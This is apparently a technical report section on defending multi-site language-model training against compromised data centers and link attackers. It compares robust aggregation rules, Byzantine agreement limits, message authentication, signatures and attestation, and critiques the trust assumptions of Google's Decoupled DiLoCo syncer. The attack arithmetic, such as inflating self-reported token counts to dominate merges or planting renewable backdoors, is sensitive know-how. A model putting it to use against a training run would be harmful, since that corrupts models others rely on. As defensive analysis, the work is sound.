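
The median, Krum and the other robust rules need each site's update separately. In ordinary data-parallel training, no machine holds all the separate updates, because the sites sum their gradients as they exchange them. An operator using a robust rule therefore has to decide where to collect the updates. A central coordinator is the simplest choice, but then every site depends on it. If the sites exchange updates directly, a compromised site can send different values to different sites.

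The figures for two to five sites below come from arithmetic unless the text names a source.

### Ring all-reduce hides the separate updates

The usual way to add gradients is ring all-reduce. With three sites, A, B and C, each site splits its gradient into three parts. A sends its first part to B, B adds its own and sends the sum to C, and C adds its own to get the total. The other two parts start at B and C, so all the links are busy at once. The totals then travel around the ring until every site has all of them.

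Suppose A and B have the values 2 and 4. C receives only their sum, 6, which would be the same if they had 36 and −30. The median depends on the individual values, so C can't compute it from the sum.

In ring all-reduce, each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its update. If every site instead sends its whole update to every other site, the factor is n − 1. For three sites, that is 2 instead of 1.33, and for five sites, it is 4 instead of 1.6.

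Coordinate-wise rules can avoid the extra traffic. The median of one weight doesn't depend on the other weights, so each site can act as coordinator for one slice of the model, collecting that slice from the others and sending back the result. This brings the traffic factor back to 2(n − 1)/n. But a compromised site can return any values for its slice, regardless of what the other sites sent, and in a three-site run that slice is a third of the weights.

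### How Google's coordinator merges updates

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes in detail a coordinator that Google calls the syncer. The syncer works with several learners, which are groups of chips that train independently. We assume here that each site runs one learner.

After every training step, a learner sends the syncer a few counts: how many steps it has taken in total, and how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment of the model. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer

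1. waits until at least K learners have sent their counts (K is the minimum quorum),
2. waits a little longer for other learners if there is time, a period called the grace window,
3. fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and gives each one a weight,
4. merges the changes since the last merge and applies the outer optimizer,
5. sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own copies.

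The learners keep training throughout. Google allows two training steps for each merge, and the grace window can use only the time left after reaching the quorum and merging. If a step takes 10 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 3 and merging takes 7, then 10 of the 20 seconds are left, and the syncer waits for somewhat less than that.

The syncer runs on ordinary processors, and Google splits it into one shard per learner. The shards combine the fragments by all-reduce, so even this coordinator doesn't collect the separate updates in one place. To use Krum or a median, Google would have to change that step. The paper's bandwidth estimates treat the data centers as members of the all-reduce ring, which suggests that each shard runs near its learner. If so, an attacker who takes over a site also controls part of the coordinator.

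### Each learner reports its own weight

The syncer calculates a learner's weight as

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor is larger for a learner that processes more data. The second is the number of tokens per step, which the paper treats as a measure of quality. Each learner reports both counts itself.

Suppose four learners have done equal work and one of them claims ten times its real number of tokens. Its weight rises by a factor of 100, which gives it 100/103, or about 97%, of the total. Claiming only 1.8 times its real number would still give it a majority, 52%. Since anyone with more than half of the weight controls a weighted median, a weighted robust rule offers no protection while the learners choose their own weights.

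*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) ignores the amount of data each participant holds because a Byzantine participant could lie about it. A company can do better, because it knows how many chips each site has. In Google's test with mixed hardware, the slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18% before Google added further variation, so with equal batches the honest weights would differ by a factor of about 1.2. A cap of 1.3 times the median weight would hardly affect honest learners and would limit a liar among four otherwise equal learners to 30% of the total weight.

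### A merge can have a single voter

Google's default is K = 1. In a test with eight learners of different speeds and no grace window, the syncer usually found only one learner ready. The model's average score was 51.4 on text and 25.7 on images, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight learners. With the grace window, the scores rose to 55.3 and 37.0.

If the only learner in a merge is compromised, the attacker chooses the whole update to the fragment being merged. With 24 fragments, the attacker could reach every weight in the model in 24 such merges. The grace window makes single-learner merges less likely but can't rule them out, because it shrinks to zero when a slow network uses up the available time.

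A merge needs three updates to tolerate one bad site, so K has to be at least 3. In a three-site run, training then stops whenever a site goes offline, and the bad site can deliberately stop it by not reporting. Even without an attacker, waiting for every learner reduced the share of time spent on useful work from 100% to 84% in the eight-learner test.

A run needs at least four sites to continue when any one is missing and still outvote a bad site among the rest. In general, if f sites may fail to report and f of those that do report may be bad, at least 2f + 1 reports must remain, so n must be at least 3f + 1. A five-site run with K = 3 can lose two sites, but merging only three updates gives a κ of at least 1, compared with 1/3 for all five.

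### Averaging lengths and directions separately

Google's outer gradients are nearly perpendicular to each other, so if M of them have the same length, their plain average is shorter by a factor of about √M. With a plain average, engineers would have to retune the outer optimizer whenever the number of learners changed. To avoid this, Google's syncer scales every outer gradient to length 1, averages the results to get a direction, and gives the merged update the average length of the originals. Both averages use the learners' weights.

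The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, is an exception. Its outer gradients are often not close to perpendicular, and Google combines them with a plain weighted average, which one site can set to any value.

In the rest of the model, separate averaging gives some accidental protection, because an enormous false update counts for no more than an honest one when the syncer computes the direction. If the weights are equal and the honest updates are exactly perpendicular, one attacker can turn the merged direction by at most 45° with three sites, 35° with four and 30° with five. With two sites, the attacker can turn it by up to 90° or cancel it.

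A steady attack can still do serious damage, because most of each honest update is noise. If honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1 that comes from a shared direction, each unit-length update contributes only 0.32 along that direction. Two honest sites together contribute 0.63 and three contribute 0.95, while the attacker can point his entire unit-length update the opposite way. He could therefore reverse the shared progress in a run of three or four sites. In a run of five, the four honest sites contribute 1.26, which outweighs him.

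The average length still has no upper limit, but with three or more sites the syncer could use the median length instead. This would add little traffic, because the lengths take up less than 0.05% of the space that the directions do. It would not help against false weights, since a learner with 97% of the weight almost entirely determines the direction.

### Google designed the system for hardware failure

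Google tested the system by simulating random chip failures. A failed chip took its whole group of chips out of the run until it returned. With 1.2 million simulated chips, eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could also shrink and grow as chips failed and returned. In these tests, failed chips stopped sending values and never sent wrong ones.

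The paper does not consider malicious learners. It cites one training run with "trustless peers", but only as another variant of DiLoCo. Self-reported weights and a quorum of one are sensible for handling hardware failure, and they become weaknesses only if an operator also relies on the system to contain a hostile site.

The recovery procedure makes a similar assumption. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the weights and the optimizer's running averages from a healthy peer. If an attacker controls that peer, the false weights last only until the syncer has sent every fragment. The syncer doesn't hold the running averages, so false ones would distort the honest site's updates until newer gradients replaced them. During that time, the honest site could in effect be a second compromised site.

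For debugging, the syncer and learners record the order of their messages, the token counts and any failures, so Google can repeat a run with bit-for-bit identical results. An operator that also kept a fingerprint of every fragment each site sent could use these records to recompute a suspicious stretch of one site's work elsewhere and check whether the fingerprints match.

### Without a coordinator, a site can send two versions

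Three sites can also exchange updates directly and each compute the median. Suppose A and B are honest and have updates 2 and 4. C sends −10 to A and 10 to B. A computes the median of 2, 4 and −10, which is 2, while B computes the median of 2, 4 and 10, which is 4. Both results are within the honest range and satisfy the bound κ = 1, but A and B now have different models.

If C keeps pulling A's merged update down and B's up, the two updates differ by an average of 1.13σ per weight at every merge, where σ is the noise in one site's update. The two models drift apart until A and B compute their gradients at such different points that comparing the gradients means little.

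*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty as a commander sending an order to his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave. In a training run, each site takes a turn as commander, and its order is "use this as my update".

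A and B could try to detect this by sending each other the values they received from C. A then has −10 directly from C and a report from B that C sent 10. Either C sent two different values or B's report is false, and A can't tell which. If C is honest, A has to use −10, and since A can't rule that out, it must always use the value it received directly. By the same reasoning, B uses 10. So if C did send two different values, A and B end up using different values for C.

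Lamport and colleagues showed that without signatures, agreement among three or more participants requires n > 3f, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of faulty ones. Tolerating one bad site therefore takes at least four sites in total. Accepting approximate agreement doesn't lower the requirement. They proved the same limit for generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he orders.

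With four sites, the recipients can agree on a sender's update by telling one another what they received and taking the majority or median. If C sends 1 to A, 5 to B and 9 to D, all three use the median, 5, as C's update. If C is honest and sends 1 to everyone, but D claims to have received 9, A and B each have two 1s and a 9, so they correctly use 1.

### Signatures prove that a site sent two versions

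B has to be able to show A what C sent, in a form that B could not have invented. Digital signatures make this possible because C signs its update with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Identifying the sender on each link isn't enough, since the generals in this problem already know who sent each message.

Suppose a run has two honest sites, A and B, with updates 2 and 4, and a Byzantine site, C. C sends its signed update to A and B, which then forward what they received to each other. If C signed −10 for A and 10 for B, the two signatures prove to both honest sites that C is Byzantine. They can exclude C and average their own updates, which gives the honest mean of 3. C does more harm by sending −10 to both, which moves the median to 2. If C sends its update only to A, B gets a valid copy from A.

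A and B usually need to forward only a short signed fingerprint of C's update. They send the full update only if one of them didn't receive it.

Dolev and Strong (1983) gave a general protocol of this kind in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*. It takes f + 1 rounds of messages, and they proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer. The protocol works for any f below n, provided that everyone knows the correct public keys and messages arrive within a known time (Decentralized Thoughts research blog, 2019).

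The second round should add little delay. A message takes about 10 milliseconds to travel one way between NVIDIA's two sites, while a DiLoCo merge can take seconds. The deadline is harder to reconcile with a system like Google's that continues without waiting for slow sites. If a message arrives late at only one honest site, the honest sites may disagree about whether to count it.

Signatures ensure that honest sites have the same list of updates, but they can't show which updates are correct. If one site signs 3 and another signs −17, the two will agree on who sent which value but have no way to decide which value is correct. The limit n > 2f therefore remains. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* likewise puts the limit for agreement with signatures at f bad participants among 2f + 1.

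Once the honest sites have the same list, each can apply a deterministic rule and get the same result, as Cambus and colleagues point out. The table gives the smallest number of sites that guarantees both a bounded error and the same result at every honest site.

| Arrangement | One bad site | Two bad sites |
|---|---|---|
| Honest coordinator | 3 | 5 |
| Direct exchange without signatures | 4 | 7 |
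| Direct exchange with signatures | 3 | 5 |

### A stricter condition would take billions of sites

The median keeps each weight within the range of the honest values for that weight. A stricter condition would require the whole merged update to lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative coefficients. For two honest updates, the hull is the line segment between them, while the median can return any point in the box that has the two updates at opposite corners.

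Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, proved that participants who exchange vectors with d entries can meet this condition only if

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

With one bad site and a model of d weights, where d is two or more, it takes at least d + 2 sites to guarantee a result in the convex hull of the honest updates. Any of the n sites' updates could be the false one, so the result has to lie in the hull of every group of n − 1 updates. For example, with one weight and the updates 1, 2 and 4, the groups cover the ranges 1 to 2, 1 to 4 and 2 to 4, and their only common point is the median, 2.

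With two weights, three updates can form a triangle. The hulls of the three pairs are its sides, and no point lies on all three. A fourth update guarantees a common point for two weights, but with three weights, four updates can form a tetrahedron, and no point lies on all four of its faces. Each additional weight requires another site, so a model with ten billion weights would need ten billion and two sites. Because the obstacle is geometric, neither a coordinator nor signatures would remove it.

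For some problems, a result outside the hull is wrong. In an example from Vaidya and Garg, the honest participants each send three probabilities that add up to 1. Agreeing on each number separately could produce 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1/2. The entries of a model update don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the relevant measure is the update's distance from the honest mean, which κ limits.

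Xiang and Vaidya (2016), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, looked for a condition between the two. If the result only has to be in the honest range for each weight separately, 3f + 1 participants are enough without signatures. If it also has to be in the hull for every pair of weights, the requirement returns to the full (d + 1)f + 1. Allowing the result to be a fixed distance outside the hull doesn't reduce that number, but an allowance that grows with the distances between honest updates can. The bound that κ provides is also relative to the honest spread.

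### What it costs to stay within the honest range

Cambus and colleagues found a price for keeping each weight within its honest range. They take the mean of every group of n − f updates, one of which is the honest mean if exactly f sites are bad, and draw the smallest ball that contains all these means. They then divide the distance between a rule's output and the honest mean by the ball's radius. For any rule that stays within the honest range, the worst-case ratio is at least

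√(½ · min(⌊(n − f)/f⌋, d))

For one bad site and a large model, this gives 1.22 for four sites, 1.41 for five and about 22 for a thousand. The paper assumes that fewer than a third of the participants are bad, so it doesn't cover one bad site out of three.

In the proof's example, each honest site changes a different weight by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, while the attacker sends only zeros. The single 1 sent for each weight might be false, so the rule has to return 0 for every weight. As in the earlier case of a rare language, the rule discards what only one site has learned.

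Calculating the ball exactly for this example gives ratios of 2, 2.12 and 2.31 for three, four and five sites, so the published bound is somewhat loose. The squared error is the honest variance times 1/(n − 2), which is the trimmed mean's κ, so the example is also a worst case for the trimmed mean.

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) averages the most compact group of n − f updates, and its result can fall outside the honest range. Cambus and colleagues show that its ratio never exceeds 2, so by their measure it beats every coordinate-wise rule in the worst case with four or five sites. For four sites, however, its κ is 2, much worse than the trimmed mean's 0.5.

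The two measures differ because the false update can enlarge the ball. If the honest sites send 2 and 4 and the attacker sends 0.1, MDA returns 1.05, an error of 1.95, which is nearly two standard deviations of the honest updates. The three possible means are 1.05, 2.05 and 3, so the radius is 0.975 and the ratio of error to radius is 2. This ratio looks acceptable because the attacker's update has increased the radius.

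κ divides by the honest spread alone, which makes it the better guide for an operator who expects a deliberate attack. A rule that always returns the center of the ball has the best possible ratio, 1, yet a single attacker can move that center as far as he likes.

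## Authentication compared with robust aggregation

A robust aggregation rule limits an update's influence based on its value. Authentication shows which site sent the update and whether anyone changed it in transit, but not whether it is correct. The two methods protect against different attackers, and a company can use both. Unless the text names a source, the costs and probabilities below come from arithmetic and the textbook properties of standard cryptography.

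### How a tag protects an update

Networks already add a checksum to each message, a short number computed from its contents. Checksums reveal accidental errors, but an attacker who changes the message can compute a new checksum. A message authentication code, or MAC, prevents this with a similar number, called a tag, that also depends on a secret key that only the sender and the receiver hold.

Suppose site A and the coordinator share two secret numbers, a = 17 and b = 30. They calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The tag for an update m is

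tag = a·m + b

If A's update is 4, the tag is 17 × 4 + 30 = 98, and A sends the update and the tag. The coordinator repeats the calculation, also gets 98 and accepts the update.

A link attacker wants to replace the 4 with −36, which is 65 modulo 101 and needs the tag 24. He has seen the 4 and its tag, 98, so he knows that 4a + b = 98 modulo 101. Every value of a from 0 to 100 fits this equation with a suitable b, and each gives a different tag for −36, so he can only guess the tag, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

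AES-GCM, a common method in network encryption, applies the same idea with 2¹²⁸ possible values instead of 101. It cuts the message into k blocks of 16 bytes and computes

tag = m₁·aᵏ + m₂·aᵏ⁻¹ + … + mₖ·a + b

An attacker who changes the message has to guess how the tag changes. The guess is right only if the secret a solves a particular polynomial equation of degree k, which has at most k solutions, so the chance of a successful forgery is at most k/2¹²⁸. For a 9,000-byte network packet, k is about 560 and the chance is less than two in 10³⁶. An attacker who tried a billion forgeries a second for a century would have less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of succeeding.

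This assumes that nobody has broken AES, the cipher that generates a and b, and that b is new for every message. If A reused 17 and 30 for an update of 2, the tag would be 64. The two updates differ by 2 and their tags by 34, so the attacker could work out that a is 17 and then forge a tag for any update.

An attacker could also record one of site A's genuine messages and deliver it again at a later merge. The tag therefore has to cover the site's name and the step number as well as the update, so that the coordinator can reject an old message even though its tag is valid.

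The receiver of a MAC holds the same key as the sender and could have made the tag itself, so the tag can't prove to anyone else who sent the message. The digital signatures described earlier avoid this problem. An operator can protect every packet with a fast MAC and have each site sign a fingerprint of its whole update once per merge.

### Authentication costs little

MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet links, adds at most 32 bytes to a packet. That is 2% of a 1,500-byte packet and less than 0.4% of a 9,000-byte one. IPsec, which also works across routers, typically adds 50 to 80 bytes, or less than 1% of a 9,000-byte packet.

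Encrypting and authenticating the traffic also takes little computation. Suppose one processor core can do both at 2 gigabytes per second, a conservative figure for processors with built-in AES instructions. The 0.84 gigabits per second that Google's newer DiLoCo variant needed in simulation would then take about 5% of one core. The 198 gigabits per second of ordinary data parallelism would take about 12 cores to send and another 12 to receive, at a site that has thousands of GPUs. Network equipment with built-in MACsec can usually take over this work at the full speed of the link.

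The receiver has to wait for a whole packet before it can check the tag. At 100 gigabits per second, a 9,000-byte packet arrives in 0.7 microseconds, while a message takes about 10 milliseconds to travel between NVIDIA's two sites.

Signatures add little traffic, because a typical one is 64 bytes long however large the update is. If a 12-billion-parameter model is split into 24 equal fragments, each is 1 gigabyte at two bytes per weight. A core that can hash 1 gigabyte per second needs one second to compute the hash that gets signed, and several cores can share the work. Sending the same fragment over a 5-gigabit-per-second link takes 1.6 seconds. A robust rule can add more overhead than signing does through traffic alone. If three sites send each other their full updates instead of using ring all-reduce, they send 50% more data.

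### NCCL does not authenticate by default

Many laboratories use NVIDIA's NCCL library to exchange gradients between GPUs, and *NCCL Deep Dive* describes a newer feature that lets it work across several data centers. According to the library's installation guide, *Setup*, NCCL doesn't encrypt network traffic by default, and users are responsible for providing a secure network.

Developers can build NCCL with TLS 1.3 and give it a secret key of at least 32 bytes. If they set a key but encryption can't start, NCCL returns an error rather than continuing unprotected.

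The option covers only NCCL's own TCP connections. It doesn't cover NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other, or plugins with their own means of transport. It also excludes InfiniBand and other forms of remote direct memory access, in which network hardware writes directly into another machine's memory. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) names NVLink and InfiniBand among the technologies that give the library its speed, so the option appears to miss some of the fastest paths. A company can avoid this problem by placing encryption devices at the edge of each site, where they protect all outgoing traffic whichever protocol the GPUs use.

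Another weakness of NCCL's option against a site attacker is that every process in a run uses the same key. Knowing the key proves that a machine belongs to the run, but not which site it is at. An attacker who takes over site C and can also reach A's link to the coordinator could use C's copy of the key to pose as A. Signatures or a separate key for each pair of sites would prevent this.

### Against a link attacker, authentication keeps the exact mean

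Suppose three honest sites, A, B and C, send updates of 2, 4 and 6, whose mean is 4. An attacker on C's link changes the 6 to −36. Plain averaging then gives −10, and the median gives 2. With authentication, the coordinator rejects the −36 because its tag is wrong and asks C to resend the update. If the new copy arrives intact, the average is 4.

The median also wastes about a quarter of the data's value when nobody attacks, and it still lets an attacker shift each weight by an average of 0.56σ. Authentication avoids both problems because the coordinator can tell which update to reject without comparing the values.

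Neither authentication nor a robust rule can force a message to arrive. If the attacker blocks everything C sends, the coordinator has to wait or continue with the average of A and B, which is 3. A second route between the sites would make blocking harder.

### Without authentication, f has no limit

Robust rules assume that at most f updates are false, but an attacker on a link can exceed that limit without controlling any site. Suppose site A sends 2, and the updates from B and C reach the coordinator over the same cable. An attacker on that cable can change both to −10, which makes the median −10. With five sites, he needs to alter only three messages.

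Ring all-reduce makes it easier to tamper with gradients in transit, because each link carries partial sums of several sites' gradients. An attacker who alters the sums on one link can change the total for parts of the model without interfering with the other links.

The coordinator also has to send the merged update back to the sites. If the attacker replaces it on the way to site B, he chooses B's next model regardless of which aggregation rule the coordinator used. Authentication therefore has to cover traffic in both directions.

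An attacker could even invent participants. With three genuine sites, four fake ones would be a majority. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that a service with huge numbers of fake accounts should improve its checks on participants before it deploys federated learning. A company with five sites can exclude fake sites much more easily, with a fixed list of five public keys.

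### A compromised site can sign a harmful update

An attacker who controls site C can use C's keys to tag any update. The coordinator receives −36 with a valid tag, and the plain average is −10 again. Tags can't prevent this, because the update did come from C and nobody changed it on the way.

Authentication still limits the attacker to C's vote, as long as each site has its own key. It also enables the defenses that rely on past updates. If C's key is in protected hardware, the attacker can use it while he controls the site but can't copy it.

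Signatures also create a record if the coordinator logs a signed fingerprint of every update. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. The other sites would notice the change if they had kept a copy of the latest fingerprint. The operator also needs to store the updates to examine them later, because a fingerprint shows only whether a stored copy is genuine.

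With three or more sites, a robust rule also limits how much harm one site's update can do at each merge. With two sites, the operator needs outside information or can refuse to merge updates that are too far apart.

Under plain averaging, the attacker can move a weight by 100σ in a single merge, where σ is the noise in one honest site's update. If the model's own gradient didn't oppose the attack, the average pushes calculated earlier would produce the same change in about 180 merges with the median of three, 240 with the trimmed mean of four and 290 with the trimmed mean of five. In a run with 10-second steps that merges each fragment every 24 steps, 180 merges take about 12 hours, which gives the operator some time, but not much, to notice the attack.

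### Proving which code a site ran

Remote attestation goes a step further than a signature. It lets a machine prove to a distant verifier which software it started.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old proof.
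4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

The approved software can connect this proof to training by creating a new signing key inside protected memory and including the public half in the proof. An update with a valid signature from that key came from the approved software, unless someone has broken the protection.

NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes a working attestation system for federated learning. Each participant presents signed evidence about its hardware and software, and the others check it against their own security policies. A participant can refuse to exchange models if the evidence doesn't satisfy its policy.

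Attestation could be particularly useful with two sites. If sites A and B send conflicting updates and only B fails the check, the operator has a reason to trust A that doesn't depend on the updates themselves. If both pass, attestation doesn't help the operator choose between them.

The proof identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is free of bugs, and an attacker may exploit a bug after the machine has started. It also doesn't verify the training data, so approved software can compute a harmful gradient from poisoned text.

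The hardware has gaps too. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that the security claims for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. An attacker at a site may well be an insider who can open the machines. Thiergart and colleagues add that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so a flaw there can undermine both. Closing these gaps may take years because manufacturers have to design the protections into the chips.

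If every site uses the same chip, a single flaw in it could let an attacker forge attestations at all of them. A robust aggregation rule would then have no honest majority to rely on.

### What the official guidance recommends

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), discusses robust rules in its catalog of attacks on machine learning, but doesn't rely on them. It notes that determined attackers can get around the rules by searching for harmful updates that the rules still accept. Clipping and adding noise help somewhat, but usually reduce accuracy and don't stop every attack. NIST also considers it an open problem to protect models from attackers who control the training software's source code.

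The real incidents on NIST's list are different. With Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, for example, outsiders sent harmful data to systems that kept learning from it. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. A compromised data center would provide that control.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI laboratories. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The task force plans for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts with several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

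The draft requires traffic between facilities to pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. If a flaw in one lets altered traffic through, the other should still reject it. This addresses the weaker part of the system, because a flawed device or a stolen key is a far more realistic danger than a lucky guess at a 128-bit tag. The draft also requires links between AI chips to be encrypted, which protects the part of the route that devices at the edge of a site don't cover.

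However, Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the same draft may make multi-site training infeasible. Mainly to prevent theft of the weights, it requires machines with access to the most sensitive models to sit in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each within a single facility, and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft lists as an open question whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against such attackers.

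They suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning that exchanges gradients once a day on physical media. With 10-second steps, a day is 8,640 steps, or 360 times the interval in Google's system. The sites' models would probably drift far apart between merges, but the operator would have hours to examine each update before using it.

Other guidance focuses on protecting the sites. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage, with work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities. A follow-up RAND report extends the security levels to the know-how behind AI models, but its framework is meant to describe levels of protection, not prescribe measures.

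### The case for securing the sites and averaging

There is a good argument for a company to use its limited security staff to protect the sites and links rather than to maintain a robust aggregation rule. With two sites, a rule can't settle a disagreement between them. With three to five, it helps only if the attacker stays confined to a minority of them, but sites that belong to one company often share software and administrators.

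Suppose that over a run with three sites, an attacker has a 3% chance of taking over exactly one site and a 2% chance of taking over all three through a shared administrator account. A robust aggregation rule then helps in only three out of five successful intrusions. It cannot help when the attacker controls all three sites, but better protection for the shared account would make that less likely.

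Shared data creates a similar problem. Shuffling data among the sites makes honest updates easier to compare, but it also spreads any poisoned text to every site. The honest sites all train on that text, so a robust rule has no unusual update to filter out. The SL5 draft deals with this by screening outside data before it enters the network, although Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers.

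Shejwalkar and colleagues make the strongest published argument for trusting well-run sites. They distinguish federated learning among phones from federated learning among organizations such as banks, which they call silos, and consider two to 100 silos a realistic range. They argue that for a silo to send false updates, an attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained organization and stay there for a long time, or the organization itself would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. In ordinary data breaches, by contrast, attackers get in briefly and only steal information. They conclude that false updates are not a practical threat in federated learning among organizations.

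The argument is partly convincing, but it rests on judgment rather than an experiment. The paper's tests with silos cover poisoned data but not false updates. The poisoned data had no effect in those tests, even under plain averaging, because the many honest silos or users diluted it. Three sites are too few to dilute a bad site's data in this way. Contracts between organizations also matter little when one company owns every site. The paper doesn't consider attackers with the resources that the SL5 Task Force expects.

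An attacker also may not need to stay in the run for long. With plain averaging and few sites, one false update at one merge can replace the model. In tests with large numbers of clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found that a single client sending false updates could stop a model trained with plain averaging from learning.

### The case for a rule as a second layer

Supporters of robust aggregation can accept nearly all of this and still want a robust rule in case the other defenses fail. The SL5 draft applies the same reasoning to theft. It limits how fast data can physically leave an enclave, so that an intruder can't copy the weights quickly even if nobody notices the intrusion. A robust rule similarly limits how fast a compromised site can change the model, even if nobody detects the compromise.

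The rule also strengthens the argument about well-run sites. An attacker who could have replaced the model in one merge must now stay undetected for many, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unlikely.

A company can make the rule more useful by giving the sites separate administrators and different management software. In the three-site example, suppose this lowers the chance of losing all three from 2% to 0.5%. The rule then helps in six of seven intrusions. But the draft also includes a warning from NIST's general security catalog that more variety makes a system harder to manage and can lead to mistakes. If the additional administrators made each site easier to break into, the company might gain nothing.

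The robust aggregation layer can be simple. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm-bounding, which shortens any update above a fixed length and then takes a plain average. In their tests with phone-like clients, it protected about as well as more complicated rules. Without an attack, norm-bounding and plain averaging both reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum reached 46.9%.

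Norm-bounding even does something with two sites, because neither can send an update of unlimited length. If honest updates are perpendicular to one another and exactly as long as the limit allows, an attacker who sees them can cancel the following share of the average honest step:

(1 + √(n − 1)) / n

This gives 100% for two sites, 80% for three, 68% for four and 60% for five. The attacker can stop a two-site run but can't push it in a chosen direction at unlimited speed. However, the formula covers only a single merge. Over many merges, a steady push could still reverse the slower shared progress of three or four sites, as it could in Google's scheme that averages directions.

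Hidden behaviors, or backdoors, remain a problem for both authentication and robust aggregation. NIST notes that most backdoors fade if the compromised participants don't regularly take part in training. A data center takes part in nearly every merge, so an attacker there could keep renewing a backdoor with small updates.

On balance, authentication should come first. It adds little overhead, it protects the exact mean against link attackers, and robust rules depend on it. A robust rule is worth adding when the company has at least three sites that an attacker would have to break into separately and batches large enough to keep the lost progress small.

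### Stopping the run to investigate

Unlike a federated learning service with millions of phones, a company that owns all its sites can stop the run, inspect the machines and go back to an earlier copy of the model.

If a training run suddenly gets worse, the operator stops merging updates, saves the logs and compares each site's signed updates with its earlier ones. The operator can also recompute some of a site's steps elsewhere and compare the result with the update the site signed. If the evidence points to site C, the operator returns to a copy of the model from before the intrusion, replaces C's keys and continues with A and B. C can rejoin once engineers have rebuilt its software.

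Keeping old copies of the model is inexpensive. A 12-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes if its weights and the optimizer's two running averages are stored at four bytes per value. A daily copy for 100 days comes to about 14 terabytes. No single administrator should be able to change or delete these copies, since an intruder might control that person's account. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on protected models, and a company could do the same here.

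Stopping to investigate an attack can take less time than running a robust rule throughout. In a 100-day run at three sites, with batches ten times the noise scale, the median makes about 3% less progress per step, which adds roughly three days whether or not an attack occurs. If the operator uses plain averaging, discovers an attack after five days and investigates for three, the run loses eight days. The median therefore saves time on average only if the chance of such an attack is above 3/8, or about 38%. For the trimmed mean of five sites, which adds about one day, the threshold is about 13%. Both thresholds rest on the generous assumption that the rule would save all eight days.

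The comparison depends on whether the operator notices the attack. NIST says that attacks that make a model worse overall usually show up in standard performance measures. A hidden behavior probably wouldn't, and an attack that changes the model slowly might look like an ordinary training problem. The operator would also need to know when the intrusion began, because rolling the run back five days doesn't help if the attacker got in fifty days ago.

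Signed records make this search easier but can't replace it. If investigators find that an attacker entered C on day 40, they know which merges included C's updates from then on. They can't simply subtract those updates, because A and B computed their later gradients on a model that C had already changed. The safe choice is to repeat the run from day 40.

An attacker may also want to stop the run. An attacker who controls a site can trigger repeated investigations by sending obviously false updates, but signatures would soon show that they all come from the same site, which the operator can then exclude. If the attacker alters updates on a link, the failed authentication tags show which connection is affected, and the operator does not need to restore an earlier model because the coordinator never used the altered updates.

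### Which defense works against which attacker

In the table, "no limit" means that the attacker can set the merged update to any value. "Limited" means that a suitable rule, such as the median or the trimmed mean, limits how far the attacker can shift the update at each merge. The entries for compromised sites in the column for a rule alone assume that the attacker can't also alter messages from honest sites.

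| Attacker | Sites | Authentication with plain averaging | Robust rule alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a link, altering one site's update | 2 | Exact mean, possible delays | No limit | Exact mean, possible delays |
| On a link, altering one site's update | 3, 4 or 5 | Exact mean, possible delays | Limited | No push, but some honest work wasted |
| On links, altering most updates or the merged result | 2 to 5 | Exact mean, possible delays | No limit | No push, but some honest work wasted with three or more sites |
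| In control of one site | 2 | No limit, but a signed record | No limit | No limit without clipping, a distance threshold or a trusted reference |
| In control of one site | 3 | No limit, but a signed record | Limited while all sites are online | Limited while all sites are online, with a signed record |
| In control of one site | 4 | No limit, but a signed record | Limited, even with one site offline | Limited, even with one site offline, with a signed record |
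| In control of one site | 5 | No limit, but a signed record | Limited, even with two sites offline | Limited, even with two sites offline, with a signed record |
| In control of two sites | 3 or 4 | No limit, but a signed record | No limit | No limit, but a signed record |
| In control of two sites | 5 | No limit, but a signed record | Limited by the median while all sites are online | Limited by the median while all sites are online, with a signed record |
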